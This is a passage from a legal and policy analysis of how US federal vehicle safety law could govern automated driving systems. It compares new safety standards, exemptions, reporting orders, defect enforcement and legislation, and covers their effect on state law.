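An FMVSS would more likely work the other way round, with NHTSA having to prove that the fleet exceeds the limit. If the limit were 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, the agency would need 40 injury crashes in 20 million miles to prove this at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet with a true rate of 1.0 would almost never have that many. But a fleet with a true rate of 2.0, a third above the limit, would have fewer than 40 about 48 per cent of the time. This version is fair to manufacturers but leaves more of the risk with everyone else on the road.

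Software updates create another gap. A vehicle must meet the standards in force when it is built, and the manufacturer certifies it once, at delivery. After that, the Act relies mainly on recalls and its ban on knowingly disabling safety features. NHTSA could plausibly invoke that ban if a company released an update it knew would fail a track test. But under a crash-rate limit, the company wouldn't know that an update had broken the rule until crashes accumulated. It also isn't obvious when delivery happens if a robotaxi company keeps the cars it builds.

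The staged limit in the model clause is even less like an FMVSS, because the Act gives NHTSA no general power over fleet size.

### Safety cases and revisions

An assessor's approval of a safety case could hardly count as an objective requirement. Three agency judgements about dummies were too many for a standard to be objective, and auditing an entire safety argument involves far more. NHTSA could avoid this problem by requiring only that a safety case exist and include certain sections, which anyone can check. But that standard would regulate documents, and the Act defines a standard by how vehicles or equipment perform. Congress could remove the doubt by ordering NHTSA to issue the requirement, as the SELF DRIVE Act would.

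Under existing law, a safety case can serve as evidence of reasonable care. When a car appears to fail a test, NHTSA normally asks the manufacturer why it believed the car complied, and a good safety case would be a strong answer. The agency could even write into an ADS standard that a safety case with specified contents counts as reasonable care, which would give small companies the certainty that the truck builders wanted. Such a provision would encourage safety cases without requiring anyone to submit one to an outside assessor. NHTSA may be considering this, since the OMB entry for the planned ADS rule lists the certification section of the Act among its legal authorities.

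NHTSA can legally revise standards after experience on the road. It published 24 notices on the airbag standard in just over three years, and it lengthened the truck stopping distance from 217 feet in its 1970 proposal to 293 feet in 1976, as the new brakes proved difficult to build. But as the flasher case shows, each change needs a public notice that tells people what the agency is considering. A new standard also normally takes effect between 180 days and a year after NHTSA issues it, and it applies only to vehicles built from then on, not to cars already on the road.

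NHTSA can act faster through an interim final rule, which takes effect at once. It used one in April 2026 to postpone the deadlines for new seat-belt warnings to September 2028, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. Postponing a duty this way is much easier to defend than imposing one, because nobody needs time to prepare for a delay.

### The legal routes compared

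A new FMVSS is one of seven ways to bring driving data into federal law:

| Route | Data it could require | Whom it binds | Main limit | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New FMVSS | Whatever the test measures | Makers of new vehicles and equipment | The three criteria | Displaces different state standards on the same aspect of performance |
| FMVSS for stated ODDs | Results for each ODD a maker declares | Makers that claim that ODD | Updates can change the ODD after sale | The same, arguably only inside those ODDs |
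| Industry standard adopted as an FMVSS | Whatever the adopted text specifies | Makers of new vehicles and equipment | The three criteria, and a fixed edition | The same as any FMVSS |
| Conditions on an exemption | Miles, crashes, near misses and more | Companies that need the exemption | Usually 2,500 vehicles a year | Traffic and licensing law remain |
| Reporting order | Crashes, miles and logs | Companies named in the order | Sets no minimum for driving | None directly |
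| Defect enforcement | Records about a suspected fault | The manufacturer concerned | Needs evidence of an unreasonable risk | None directly |
| New legislation | Anything Congress chooses | Anyone Congress names | Votes | Congress decides |

The Department of Transportation's September strategy for automated vehicles is guidance and creates no binding duties, as Fischer (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, points out.

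A new FMVSS also faces a political constraint, a 2025 executive order that requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation. The OMB agenda classifies the ADS performance rule as deregulatory, presumably because it would bring uniformity, so the order may not slow that rule.

Limiting a standard to stated ODDs has some precedent. One FMVSS covers only vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 miles per hour, and the Act defines a school bus partly by how people are likely to use it. Both suggest that a "type of vehicle" can depend on use as well as construction. NHTSA could test the ODD boundary by taking a car whose system is limited to dry weather out in the rain and checking that the system does not start.

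Industry standards need careful reading before NHTSA adopts them. The dummy in the airbag case came from an SAE document that SAE's own committee regarded as a research guide. UL 4600 would have a similar weakness because it contains no pass marks. The competency standards due from the SAE consortium may fit the Act better if they are written as tests. An agency that adopts an outside document adopts only one edition, so each update needs another rulemaking.

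The United Nations regulation would have to go through the same process. According to NHTSA, countries in the agreement are expected to start adopting a new global regulation, in whole or in part, or explain in writing why they can't. NHTSA could propose the parts that work as objective tests and leave out the audits.

Exemptions give NHTSA the most freedom to set data requirements. In 2020 it attached reporting conditions when it exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle from three equipment requirements. Zoox, which makes a robotaxi without manual controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. It already had an exemption for demonstrations, but that doesn't let it charge for rides. To grant the commercial exemption, NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies with the standards and that the exemption is in the public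 interest. Covington reported at midyear that the agency had received more than a hundred comments and had not yet decided.

This leverage is shrinking as NHTSA removes requirements for pedals and gear displays, because fewer vehicles then need an exemption and the agency has fewer chances to ask for data in return.

Reporting orders rest on NHTSA's power to investigate. NHTSA could use them now to require mileage reports, subject to White House approval of the paperwork, which it had to seek again in March 2026. A reporting order can't take an unsafe fleet off the road, but it can supply the evidence for a defect case.

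Defect enforcement already uses rates. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, the federal appeals court in Washington used a "significant number of failures" to identify a defect. Defect enforcement also addresses competencies, but one company at a time. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after crash reports from Texas. The agency listed the behaviours in question as changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responding to stationary objects partly blocking that lane. A driving test could cover the same behaviours, but the investigation does not require other developers to show that their vehicles can handle them.

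Legislation could solve every problem in this section, and trucking regulation offers a model for a crash-rate limit. Under a longstanding rule of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates companies that operate trucks and buses, a carrier with more than 1.5 recordable crashes per million miles can receive a lower safety rating. The rule works legally because it applies to the operator and not to each truck. Robotaxi companies are operators too, but most of their cars are too small for FMCSA's rules. A separate bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would require NHTSA to review its standards every four years and decide exemption requests within one year.

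### What would happen to state law

Once an FMVSS is in force, a state may not have its own safety standard for "the same aspect of performance" unless it is identical to the federal one. No FMVSS covers how an ADS drives, so for now this clause does not preempt California's permits.

If NHTSA issued driving tests, the words "same aspect" would determine which state tests they displaced. In 1969 a federal appeals court read those words narrowly and let New York and Vermont ban an extra headlamp that the federal lighting standard didn't specifically cover. On that reading, a federal test for freeway merging would displace a state's merging test, unless the two were identical, but not its test for school buses. The first federal tests could therefore weaken protection in states where they replaced stricter rules.

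The next dispute may be over state restrictions such as California's freeway ban on Waymo. If NHTSA adopted a construction-zone test and Waymo passed it, the company could argue that the state may not demand more. California could reply that it was licensing a driver, as states have always done. When the driver is part of the vehicle, the state is both licensing a driver and regulating vehicle performance, and no court appears to have decided which description controls. The OMB entry lists a "patchwork" of state laws as a problem but is marked "No" under federalism, so NHTSA may not yet have worked out how much state law it means to replace.

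Under the Act, complying with a standard doesn't by itself protect a company from common-law liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice. Geistfeld's plan to limit manufacturers' liability would need a similar justification. NHTSA would have to explain why letting state courts impose a stricter duty would defeat a federal purpose, such as getting safer cars on the road sooner.

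Congress may settle some of this first. The trucking industry's main association supports a Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, meant to keep vehicle rules consistent across states (Guthrie 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). The stalled highway bill would let FMCSA override certain state rules on automated trucks. Wilson reports that House Democrats' incoming transportation leader has discouraged calls for a better bill, so those provisions may well return in the new Congress.

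### The likeliest route for each proposal

Standard driving tests would most plausibly become a new FMVSS for any vehicle with an ADS, with separate tests for each ODD and some text from the SAE consortium. NHTSA needs no new powers for this. The main legal work is to specify the props, the number of runs and any permitted failures precisely enough to survive a challenge.

A crash-rate limit could start as a condition on exemptions. For fleets without exemptions, NHTSA could order companies to report their miles and publish a crash rate above which it will normally open a defect investigation. The published rate would be guidance, so the agency would still have to prove each case, and a later administration could drop it. A binding limit on every fleet should come from Congress, preferably as a duty on operators.

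Congress would also have to change the law to make independent audits of safety cases compulsory. Until then, manufacturers can use safety cases to show reasonable care, and NHTSA can require them from companies that want exemptions.

Rules revised after crashes can begin with the reporting orders and recalls that NHTSA already uses. The agency could then add what it learns to the driving tests through ordinary amendments. Only Fodouop's faster procedure would need a new statute.
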